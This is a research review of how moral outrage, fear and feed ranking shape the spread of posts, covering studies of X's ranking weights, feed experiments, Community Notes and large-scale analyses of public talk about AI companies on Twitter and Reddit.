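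The letter Z doesn't make people share a post, so a correlation between the letter and retweets must have another explanation. One possible explanation is that longer tweets contain more of every letter and every kind of word. Almost anything can correlate with retweets in a large enough collection of tweets, and the result can depend on choices such as whether to exclude the ten most popular ones.

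The original group responded with a much larger test in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025). The paper repeated the study on 849,266 posts and combined the results of 27 studies from five laboratories. Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter* reports that in the repeat, each extra moral-emotional word predicted 15% more shares, on topics that included the killing of George Floyd and masks in the pandemic. The combined estimate was 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 19%. At that rate, three extra words predict 40% more shares, compared with 73% in the original study.

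The researchers registered their plan for the replication in advance, which limits the freedom of choice that worried Burton and colleagues. But 27 correlations don't show that the words caused the sharing. People may use strong moral language when something shocking has happened, and others might have shared the news however it was worded.

Cheng and colleagues add some support. Using language models, they found a significant link between moral content and retweets in seven of nine collections. Their work is still in progress, and their claim that language models reveal much larger effects than word lists is shaky because the word-list figures mix two kinds of words. The figures for COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation match the earlier results for moral-emotional words, while those for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 results for words that are moral but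 not emotional.

If the 12% increase in retweets is real, it may reflect a very small change in readers' behaviour. Retweet counts include everyone along the chain, so they already include the compounded effect of slight differences at each step. Suppose each view of a post leads to 0.80 further views on average, all through reposts. Readers would then need to be only about 2% more likely to repost for total reposts to rise by 12%.

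### Outraging headlines and false ones

In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied whether false news provokes more outrage than reliable news. They collected more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and classed the links by the quality of the website they came from. Links from low-quality sites got more of Facebook's "angry" reactions. On Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for low-quality sites, depending on the dataset. The difference remained in a comparison of links to both kinds of site from the same users, which was meant to keep the audiences similar.

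Outrage and sharing were also correlated on both platforms, for reliable and unreliable sites alike. These data don't show whether outrage led to more sharing, since a tweet that spreads widely reaches more strangers, who may reply more angrily.

McLoughlin and colleagues ran two experiments using headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had judged individually. In one, 730 Americans rated how likely they would be to share each of 20 headlines. They were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage, and it made no difference whether the headlines were true. This is better evidence of cause than a count of retweets, because the researchers decided what people saw. However, people reported what they would share, which may differ from what they do share. The researchers also used existing headlines instead of rewriting the same ones to provoke more or less outrage, so the more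 outraging headlines may have differed in other ways.

In the other experiment, 745 people rated the headlines' accuracy. They could tell true from false to some extent, and outrage did not significantly change how well they did so. But the result was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Outrage could have roughly doubled the gap between their ratings of true and false headlines, or narrowed it by more than half.

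The claim that outrage makes posts less accurate has the weakest support. Unreliable websites publish more material that outrages people, perhaps because it gets shared, but that doesn't mean an outraged post is likely to be false, since reports of real wrongdoing also make people angry. McLoughlin and colleagues also found that Facebook users more often shared links without opening them when the links drew angry reactions, but they found a similar pattern for every other emotional reaction.

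These results raise doubts about accuracy prompts, which Johan Ugander favours as a remedy for false news. A reminder to think about accuracy can help people who want to be accurate, but McLoughlin and colleagues suspect that many people share stories that provoke outrage to show where they stand. They also suspect that anyone caught sharing a false one can say they only meant it was "outrageous if true". People could easily share a screenshot of an alarming AI test for the same reason and with the same excuse.

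### What likes teach people to post

Outrage may also become more common because people learn that it gets a response. For the 2021 study, Brady and colleagues collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 users and checked whether people expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets had done well. About half the users had tweeted about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh, and the rest about United Airlines, after a viral video showed airport security officers forcibly removing a passenger from an overbooked plane.

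A user whose outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The increase was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer. This small effect could add up if it happens day after day, and a ranking system that shows angry posts to more people would increase the likes that drive it. The United Airlines group is more useful for understanding disputes about AI companies, because its members were less political and had a company to be angry with. That group showed the same effect for outrage, but not for negative feeling in general.

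The researchers then ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through an invented feed, then repeatedly chose which of two political tweets to post, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. Those who had just seen a mostly outraged feed picked the outraged tweet in their first choice by odds of about five to one. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people chose them more often as the rounds went on.

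The second experiment rewarded some participants for choosing neutral tweets, and they learned to choose them. Participants used likes to learn what the invented audience seemed to want, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI forums can reward careful posts. The experiments show that people can learn from likes when given a reason to try, but not how hard they try on an ordinary day.

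### Overestimating other people's anger

An outraged post may make its author seem angrier than they were. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) messaged people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about American politics to ask how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and guessed how outraged the writers had felt. In three studies, the readers' guesses were about 0.6 points too high on a seven-point scale. They did not overestimate happiness. Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage more, though the correlation was modest (about 0.2).

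It is unclear why readers perceived more anger in posts than the posts' authors reported feeling. Readers may see anger that isn't there, or authors may write more angrily than they feel. Authors may also have played down their anger when a university research team asked about it. The finding makes outrage harder to measure, because most of the classifiers' training labels come from strangers' impressions of a post, and strangers seem to overestimate the author's anger.

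Brady and colleagues then built two feeds of tweets whose authors had reported similar levels of outrage. Readers had greatly overestimated the authors' outrage in the first feed's tweets and judged it more accurately in the second's. People who saw the first feed rated the whole group's outrage at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.5 among those who saw the second. In a further experiment, people shown the first kind of feed also thought outraged posts were more acceptable in the group and believed its members disliked their political opponents more.

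This is partly because the researchers had picked tweets that looked angry. But people rated the group as angrier than the average of its individual tweets, which suggests that the angriest tweets had more influence on their judgment. Someone who reads a few dozen replies to an AI company's announcement could make the same mistake and conclude that the whole field is enraged. If that reader then posts angrily to fit in, or keeps a milder opinion private, this creates the kind of social pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe in availability cascades.

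### Fear and anger in disputes about AI

None of these studies tested disputes about AI. The closest subjects are the United Airlines scandal, which involved anger at a company, and perhaps cryptocurrency, which involves arguments over regulating a new technology. Yuan and Chang (2026), in *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design*, compared more than three million TikTok and Instagram posts from the 2024 US election. They found that talk about cryptocurrency appealed to loyalty and authority more than any other topic they studied, with regulation presented as government overreach, which suggests that a technical policy question can become a moral one. Their evidence on which values were involved is weak, however, because the word list they used identified the right value only 26% of the time when Cheng and colleagues tested it on tweets.

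Yuan and Chang also found that the same issue could do well on one platform and poorly on another. Moralised posts about abortion and immigration spread widely on TikTok, while economic posts did better on Instagram. A result from Twitter therefore may not hold for a video about AI on TikTok.

The larger difficulty is that warnings about AI escaping human control may frighten people without accusing anyone. Such warnings aren't moral outrage, and a measure of moral-emotional words will largely miss them. The 2017 study also tested words that were emotional but not moral, including "fear". Each of these words predicted 15% more retweets for same-sex marriage, 8% more for climate change and no extra retweets for gun control. The list covered many other emotions, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fear.

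Other research gives fear a larger role. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) examined three months of New York Times articles and concluded that readers share articles that stir them up, whether with awe, anger or anxiety, and are less likely to share sad ones.

A series of studies described in PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* suggests that people treat large counts of likes and shares as a sign of which threats deserve their concern. If so, a frightening AI post could become more frightening as it gains likes and shares.

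Many AI safety controversies combine a warning that is mainly frightening ("this model is dangerous") with an accusation that provokes outrage ("they knew and released it anyway"). Existing studies suggest that adding the accusation would increase comments and probably shares, but by an unknown amount. Moral contagion was also stronger among people with the same politics, so it may be weaker for AI, where opinions don't divide neatly by party. A fairly simple experiment could test the effect of outrage directly by showing random groups of people the same warning about an AI model in frightened, angry or neutral wording and recording how often each group shares it.

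### Outrage as a check on companies

Outrage can be useful. Brady and colleagues point out in the 2021 study that it leads people to punish wrongdoing, cooperate and act together for social change. An AI company's employees and customers often have few other ways to hold it accountable for a decision, and a public accusation can hurt the company long before a court or regulator acts. The 20 House Democrats who demanded answers from OpenAI in October 2026 were responding to firings that the three researchers had disputed in public.

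Some online anger looks more like enforcing social norms than trolling. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. This is hard to explain if aggressive commenters are mainly hiding from the consequences, but makes more sense if they believe they are defending a standard and don't mind others knowing.

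PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* describes a study that compared 1.2 million posts on X with the signatures on the 24,785 Change.org petitions they linked to. The study found that outrage helped the petitions spread but did not always lead people to sign them. A company facing an angry thread may reasonably decide to wait for it to pass.

Punishment can also go too far because nobody decides when there has been enough. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* suggests that a few strong critics online can attract others who happen to see their posts, and that the growing group becomes more visible and draws in still more people, until the total punishment exceeds what the offence deserves. The paper raises this as a question for future experiments. In an AI dispute, the target may as easily be a named engineer, who has no press office, as a company.

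## Tests of feed ranking and crowd-written corrections

People seem more willing to share outraged posts, at least about American politics, and a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions could spread them further. Researchers have tested this by comparing a ranked feed with another feed, and by changing what people see and asking them about it later. They have done each several times, nearly always with political posts.

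### The weights in X's formula

X ranks posts by a weighted sum of the reactions it predicts, and it published the weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply or a quote, and 20 for copying the post's link to pass it on. The negative weights are larger in magnitude: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

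Suppose X is ranking two posts for one user, both about the same failed safety test. One is a careful thread about what the test measured, and the other accuses the company of lying. The example below uses the August weights and invented probabilities.

| Reaction | Weight | Careful thread: chance | Points | Accusation: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 3% | 0.015 |
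| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.058 | | 0.078 |

The accusation ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it and 20 times as likely to report it. If a reply had the same weight as a repost, the careful thread would score 0.042 and the accusation −0.002. With the weights unchanged, even a rise in the chance of a report from 2 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 would lower the accusation's score to 0.055, just below the careful thread's.

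X's formula multiplies the August weights by predicted chances, not counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes. Some people had read the weights that way, and X added a note the next day explaining the formula. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect the score. According to Antipov, X also counts a negative reaction towards ranking only if the person saw the post in their home feed. People who share a link to a post in a group chat and all report it should therefore lower its ranking less than they hope.

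Replies used to matter even more. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, describes a 2023 version of the formula in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, or 75 if the tweet's author responded. *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that platforms often change such weights. X has already changed some of those it published in August.

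In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the X user Mick interprets a release from about the start of December 2026 and lists weights of 0.708 for a like, −55.72 for "not interested" and 20 for a reply between people who follow each other. Mick gives no current weight for a reply to a stranger, the kind that matters most once a post spreads beyond its author's circle. X has also created a label for posts that fish for replies, which removes the points they would earn from replies. Mick thinks the label is probably in force but could not confirm this from the public code.

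The weights alone don't show which posts do well, and the published code may differ from what X runs. Musk promised in July 2026 to let outside reviewers check that the two match, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Researchers still have to look at people's feeds to find out what the system favours.

### Ranked feeds compared with feeds in time order

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in the user's ranked feed, covering the page so that the user couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets in random order. For each tweet, users rated the emotions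 its author expressed and how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the other side.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological feed. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much tweets in the chronological feed varied.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
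|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of tweets in the time-order feed. Ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. The ranked feed also contained more anxiety, but the difference (0.23) was about half as large as for anger. The anxiety result is relevant to AI because many warnings about it are more frightening than angry.

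Readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness, when shown the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the feed to make people happier and less angry, since a platform's owners want users to come back.

This is better evidence about ranking than the studies that count retweets, because each user's two feeds reflected the same choices about whom to follow. In the retweet studies, angry tweets might get more retweets because some people choose to follow angry accounts. GPT-4's labels for the tweets showed the same pattern as the readers' answers.

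Only the ranked feed could include tweets by strangers, so the audit doesn't separate the effect of adding those tweets from the effect of reordering the rest. Its participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The audit may also understate the effect of ranking, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and those accounts' tweets then appear in the time-order feed too.

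Later studies found that X's ranked feed still differed from the feeds users chose for themselves. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from each of two feeds, one ranked and one in time order, for several hundred users (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the time-order feed. Posts by news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts by political activists 27% more often. The study didn't look at AI separately, but if the same pattern holds there, a campaigner's account of a dispute would have an advantage over a newspaper's.

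Replies may explain part of the difference. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users about their personal values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, while the ranked feed favoured posts that didn't. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8% of participants' reactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what X showed them next. People often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and X seems to have shown them more such posts as a result. The study was observational, so it can't establish that the replies were the cause.

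X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that angry replies had indeed been the largest source of ragebait (posts designed to make people angry). According to Bier, X changed the system in July 2026 to give much more weight to how likely a user was to reply to friends' posts, and this cut ragebait by "an order of magnitude". This is a large claim for a company to make about its own product, and an outside audit could check it. If Bier is right, the worst figures from 2023 and 2024 overstate the problem today.

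### Ranking by what users say they want

One apparent remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this by picking, from about twenty tweets each user had judged, the ten that the user most wanted more of. The resulting feeds contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranked feed, and more happiness.

But hostility fell mainly because users had removed attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and much of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents. In debates about AI, such a feed might show a safety researcher fewer posts that mock safety research but about as many that mock its critics.

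A small change to the ranking greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. When users had rated several tweets equally, the researchers favored tweets without hostility instead of choosing at random. They had only about twenty tweets per user to rank, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so the results might be better or worse on a platform choosing from millions of posts.

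Feeds ranked by users' stated values can also look very different from the ones people have now. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people set how much they wanted their X feeds to reflect values such as caring, achievement and novelty. Across 188 reranked feeds, the average correlation between the new order and X's order was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

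### Experiments that changed real feeds

An audit can show that a feed contains more anger without showing that the feed changes anyone's mind. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that tested for such changes by altering the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers did not need X's permission because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted and reordered the feed before displaying it.

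A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

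Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that begin close to zero. Changing the feed also affected anger by about 5 points out of 100 when people answered questions inside the feed, but not in the survey after the experiment, so this effect apparently did not last.

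The experiment found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. In these data, political posts in general drew more reactions, but hostile ones got no more engagement than moderate ones. This casts some doubt on the idea that platforms show hostile posts because hostility increases engagement.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report a larger and longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative ranking systems, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Two systems worked best. One promoted thoughtful posts and demoted insults and moral outrage, and the other added posts from reliable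 news sources. Promoting thoughtful posts without demoting anything had no significant effect.

Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a platform might be able to show less outrage without losing its audience. However, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the alternative rankings didn't improve well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effects.

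Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or in time order. Among people who had previously used the time-order feed, switching to the ranked one moved political opinions to the right. The switch made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. A combined measure of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

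Switching in the opposite direction, from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one, had no detectable effect on people's opinions compared with staying on the ranked feed. A lack of participants doesn't explain this, because that half of the experiment had about three times as many people as the half where effects appeared. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

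### Why the Meta studies found so little

These results seem to conflict with the best-known experiments on feeds, which academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election and published in 2023. In separate tests, they put posts in time order, removed reshared posts, and showed people less from politically like-minded sources. According to Stray and colleagues' summary, none of these changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes. Showing posts in time order changed how much political content people saw and made them use the platforms less.

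Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Meta researchers may have missed an effect that ranking had already had, because they took the ranked feed away from people who had long been using it. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later returned to a chronological feed. This explanation fits the X results well, since turning ranking off had no effect on attitudes there either.

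The explanation isn't certain. Only 24% of the X participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, and they were older and better educated than the rest. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but people who change a default setting may also react differently to what they see.

The researchers also made different changes to the feed. Showing posts in time order alters the whole feed and may remove useful political news along with hostility, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they thought would increase hostility between parties. The studies measured different attitudes too. How someone feels about a political party may be harder to shift in a few weeks than an opinion about a criminal case in the news. Gauthier and colleagues, like the Meta studies, found no change in feelings about parties, but they did find changes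 in opinions on current issues. Facebook in 2020 was also a different platform from X in 2023, with a different owner.

Experiments of this kind don't capture the effect of changing everyone's feed at once. Changing a few thousand feeds barely changes the incentives of the people whose posts appear in them. If X stopped rewarding outraged replies for everyone, people who post for attention might write differently, and then even users with chronological feeds would see different posts.

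For disputes about AI, the finding on current issues is probably more relevant than the one on party loyalty. Many people have no settled opinion on whether an AI company has behaved responsibly, so their views are easier to change. But the political effects were small even for people who used the ranked feed for seven weeks, so a single viral thread is unlikely to change many readers' minds.

### How Community Notes chooses a correction

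Ranking affects how far a post spreads. X also lets volunteers correct posts as they spread, through a programme called Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays a note beneath the post if the ratings meet its standard.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp choose the notes. To avoid this, the software looks for notes that please raters who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the original method in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's earlier title. The software fits this equation to all the ratings:

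Predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The software infers the positions from the pattern of ratings, without information about anyone's politics. Raters who tend to like the same notes get similar positions, and the main division has resembled the one between left and right. If a note appeals to only one camp, the last part of the equation accounts for its popularity, and its helpfulness score stays low. The original threshold for displaying a note was a helpfulness score of 0.40.

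Suppose a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. A thousand raters have a position of +1, a hundred have a position of −1, and the baseline and average generosity add up to 0.30. In the larger camp, 90% find the first note helpful, compared with 10% in the smaller camp. The equation fits these ratings if the note's helpfulness is 0.20 and its position is 0.40, since 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.90 for the larger camp and 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.10 for the smaller one. In both camps, 75% find a second note helpful, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.45. X displays the second note, although a larger share of all raters, 83%, found the first one helpful.

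This should make it hard for supporters or critics of AI companies to get a note shown just by outnumbering the other side. But the protection may be weaker than it looks, because opinions about AI don't follow party lines. A Democrat and a Republican who both fear superintelligent AI could approve the same one-sided note, and the software might count this as agreement between opponents. Volunteers also can't settle disputes about forecasts, and neither can professional fact-checkers.

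### The effect of notes on reach and anger

In *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. They compared each post that displayed a note with a combination of similar posts that didn't. They estimated that after a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts, 44% fewer likes, 23% fewer replies and 14% fewer views than it would have without the note.

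Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12%. Since 12 is about a quarter of 46, roughly three quarters of the reposts had probably already happened by the time the average note appeared. Notes are slow partly because somebody has to write one and enough people from different camps have to rate it. A false claim about an AI company could easily reach most of its audience, including reporters, while volunteers are still rating the note.

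Notes also make replies angrier. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, studied 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that received notes in the first four months after the programme's general launch in December 2022. They looked for a sudden change in the replies when the note appeared, reasoning that little else about the post would have changed then. Anger rose by 13% and moral outrage by 16%, with larger increases for political posts. The replies mostly addressed the post or its author, which suggests that people were angry about being misled rather than about the correction.

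A note may still reduce the total amount of outrage under a post. If replies fall by 23% and the remaining ones contain 16% more outrage, the total falls by about 11% (0.77 × 1.16 ≈ 0.89). This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different posts. A reduction of that size also wouldn't be much comfort to an AI researcher who made an honest mistake about a test and then received a thousand replies accusing them of lying.

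### An audit of posts about AI

All of these studies measured political content or posts in general, and none reports a separate result for AI. Milli and colleagues' method would work for AI posts, but it would need a larger sample. If one tweet in a hundred were about AI, ten tweets from each of 806 ranked feeds would yield only about 80 AI tweets. Researchers would do better to recruit people who already follow AI accounts and collect a few hundred posts from each feed.

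Researchers should collect each person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment, as Milli and colleagues did. People who don't know which feed a post came from could then sort the AI posts into accusations, frightening warnings, defences of companies and plain reports of results. If accusations made up a larger share of the ranked feed, ranking would be amplifying them. Equal shares would mean that people see accusations mainly because of whom they follow. Repeating the comparison with only posts from accounts each person follows would show whether any difference came from reordering those posts or from adding posts by strangers.

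Researchers could randomly move accusations about AI down the feeds of a second group of participants for several weeks, then ask them about AI risk, trust in the companies and how important they consider the issue. The researchers should include people who are new to ranked feeds, since turning ranking off may come too late to change anything for existing users. They would also have to repeat the audit in quiet weeks and during disputes, because X's ranking weights and the number of angry posts both change.

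X belongs to SpaceXAI, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the audit should also compare the reach of accusations against those two companies with the reach of similar accusations against SpaceXAI.

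## Large-scale studies of posts and videos about AI

Researchers who study posts about AI usually collect a very large number of them, have a language model label each one, and count the labels, which is simpler than running experiments or auditing feeds. Few of these studies isolate AI safety controversies, because many people who post about AI are writing about products they use. The results also depend heavily on decisions researchers make before counting.

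### How researchers collect and label posts

Reddit consists of forums called subreddits, each with its own subject. A researcher who wants to know what Reddit users think of AI can search for keywords or collect everything from chosen subreddits. A search for "ChatGPT" and "artificial intelligence" will miss someone who writes only "so tired of this slop". In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried keyword selection on posts they had sampled by hand from subreddits that support, oppose or debate AI, and it kept fewer than a third of them.

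Collecting whole subreddits avoids this problem, but the results then depend largely on which subreddits are chosen. r/ChatGPT, for example, attracts ChatGPT users, so it is a better place to find complaints about the service than arguments about extinction. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) collected 2,428 posts from r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction. Addiction and dependency were the main theme of 15% of the coded posts, and existential risk and related worries about uncontrolled AI were the main theme of 12%. Those shares are a poor guide to Reddit as a whole, because the sample combines a forum about the dangers of AI with one about compulsive chatbot use. The emotions in the posts are more informative. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk, which fits the idea that warnings about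 runaway AI frighten people more than they outrage them.

Researchers then remove posts that their software can't use. Zhang and colleagues dropped deleted posts and posts with fewer than five words beneath the title. This left 64,776 of the 166,045 posts from the polarised subreddits (those that support, oppose or debate AI), and 516 of the 5,444 posts from r/FuckAI. People who post a meme or a screenshot often write only a title, so this step probably removes much of the material that spreads disputes about AI between platforms.

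Researchers can't read a million posts, so they have a language model label them and people check a sample. The choice of model can greatly affect the results. Three members of Zhang's team read 766 posts and marked 112 of them, or 15%, as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The team then had eight language models label the same posts. Judging by the error rates they report, GLM-4-32B called about 8% of the posts toxic, GPT-5.4-mini about 16% and GPT-5-mini about 29%. They used GPT-5.4-mini, which agreed best with the human readers. Without that check, they could have picked GPT-5-mini and reported almost twice as many toxic posts.

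The human labels can be unreliable too. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, asked five people per post whether it expressed trust in AI, distrust, both or neither. The labelers' agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers dropped posts without a majority label, as Park and colleagues did with YouTube titles, so their models' test scores are probably too high.

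A consistent error distorts a trend less than it distorts the percentage for any one year. If a model overcounts negative posts by a fifth every year, all the percentages will be too high, but they will still show whether negativity is rising. However, the error may change as language changes. Users invent insults such as "clanker" for a robot or chatbot, and jokes that were friendly in 2023 may be bitter by 2026.

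### Who welcomed ChatGPT and who feared it

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 3.8 million tweets that named ChatGPT in the two months after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. The tweets came from 1.6 million users. About 51% were neutral, 31% positive and 18% negative.

The researchers wanted to know whether people judged ChatGPT by what it might do to their own jobs. They had a language model infer each user's occupation from the user's profile, then used O*NET, a US government database of jobs, to look up how much writing, programming and mathematics that occupation requires. Each extra unit of mathematical skill was associated with about 9% higher odds of a positive tweet rather than a neutral one, and each extra unit of writing skill with about 10% lower odds. Programmers joined the conversation earlier than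 most, while writers and editors joined late.

One incident shows what the writers were worried about. On 10 December, less than two weeks after the launch, a user tweeted about publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools. The tweet spread widely and drew many angry replies from authors, editors and art directors, who objected on ethical grounds and feared that creative work would lose its value. The controversy did not concern machines escaping human control.

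Rauchfleisch and colleagues also compared countries, using a standard index that scores national cultures from roughly 0 to 100 on individualism. Users in more individualist countries started tweeting about ChatGPT sooner but were more negative. A 50-point higher score was associated with about 35% higher odds of a tweet being negative rather than neutral. Earlier surveys within the United States had instead found that individualists liked AI more, and the researchers have no firm explanation for the difference.

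Their most useful result is that the conversation became more critical as the weeks passed, which they attribute mainly to new people joining, not to early enthusiasts changing their minds. Suppose 100 programmers are tweeting about ChatGPT and 60% of their tweets are positive. Then 300 writers join, and 20% of their tweets are positive. If everyone tweets equally often, the positive share falls from 60% to 30%, although nobody has changed their mind.

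The data support the first half of this explanation better than the second. People who joined later were less positive on average, and they more often had writing jobs. But the analysis gives each user a single average score for the whole period, so it can't rule out that some early enthusiasts also became less positive. The researchers could identify an occupation for only 31% of users, and people who put their job in their profile may tweet about AI differently from people who don't.

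### Reddit after a new model

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) tracked opinion over a longer period, using 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 in 20 subreddits about AI companies and their products. A language model identified the AI systems mentioned in each post. If a post mentioned only one system, the model labelled the post as positive, neutral or negative towards it. Overall, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral.

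The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the neutral share fell from about 45% to 33% and the positive share hardly changed. Posts about Google shifted similarly, but less. Posts about Anthropic, by contrast, became more favorable between late 2023 and late 2025, with the negative share falling from 49% to 27% and the positive share rising from about 20% to 35%.

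The researchers also compared posts before and after the release of each new model. The period they compared depended on how often the company released models, and ranged from 25 days on each side of a release for the Chinese company DeepSeek to 131 days for xAI.

| Release | Company | Change in positive share (points) | Change in negative share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | Anthropic | +5.3 | −10.5 |
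| Gemini 2.5 | Google | +3.7 | +0.1 |
| Claude 4.1 | Anthropic | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | −8.1 | +16.0 |

The posts behind the GPT-5 figure were mostly complaints from customers, and the complaints that grew most were not about the model being dangerous. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users were used to, and they wanted it back. Some had lost a way of working that depended on it, and others wrote as though they had lost a friend. They complained about forced upgrades, worse answers and inconsistent behaviour.

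Some of the negative posts came from people who wanted fewer safeguards. "Perceived Limitations & Censorship" was among the complaints that subsided after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The negative share could therefore rise after a company made its model more cautious, and a safety advocate who quoted the rise as evidence of public concern would be mistaking objections to safeguards for support for them.

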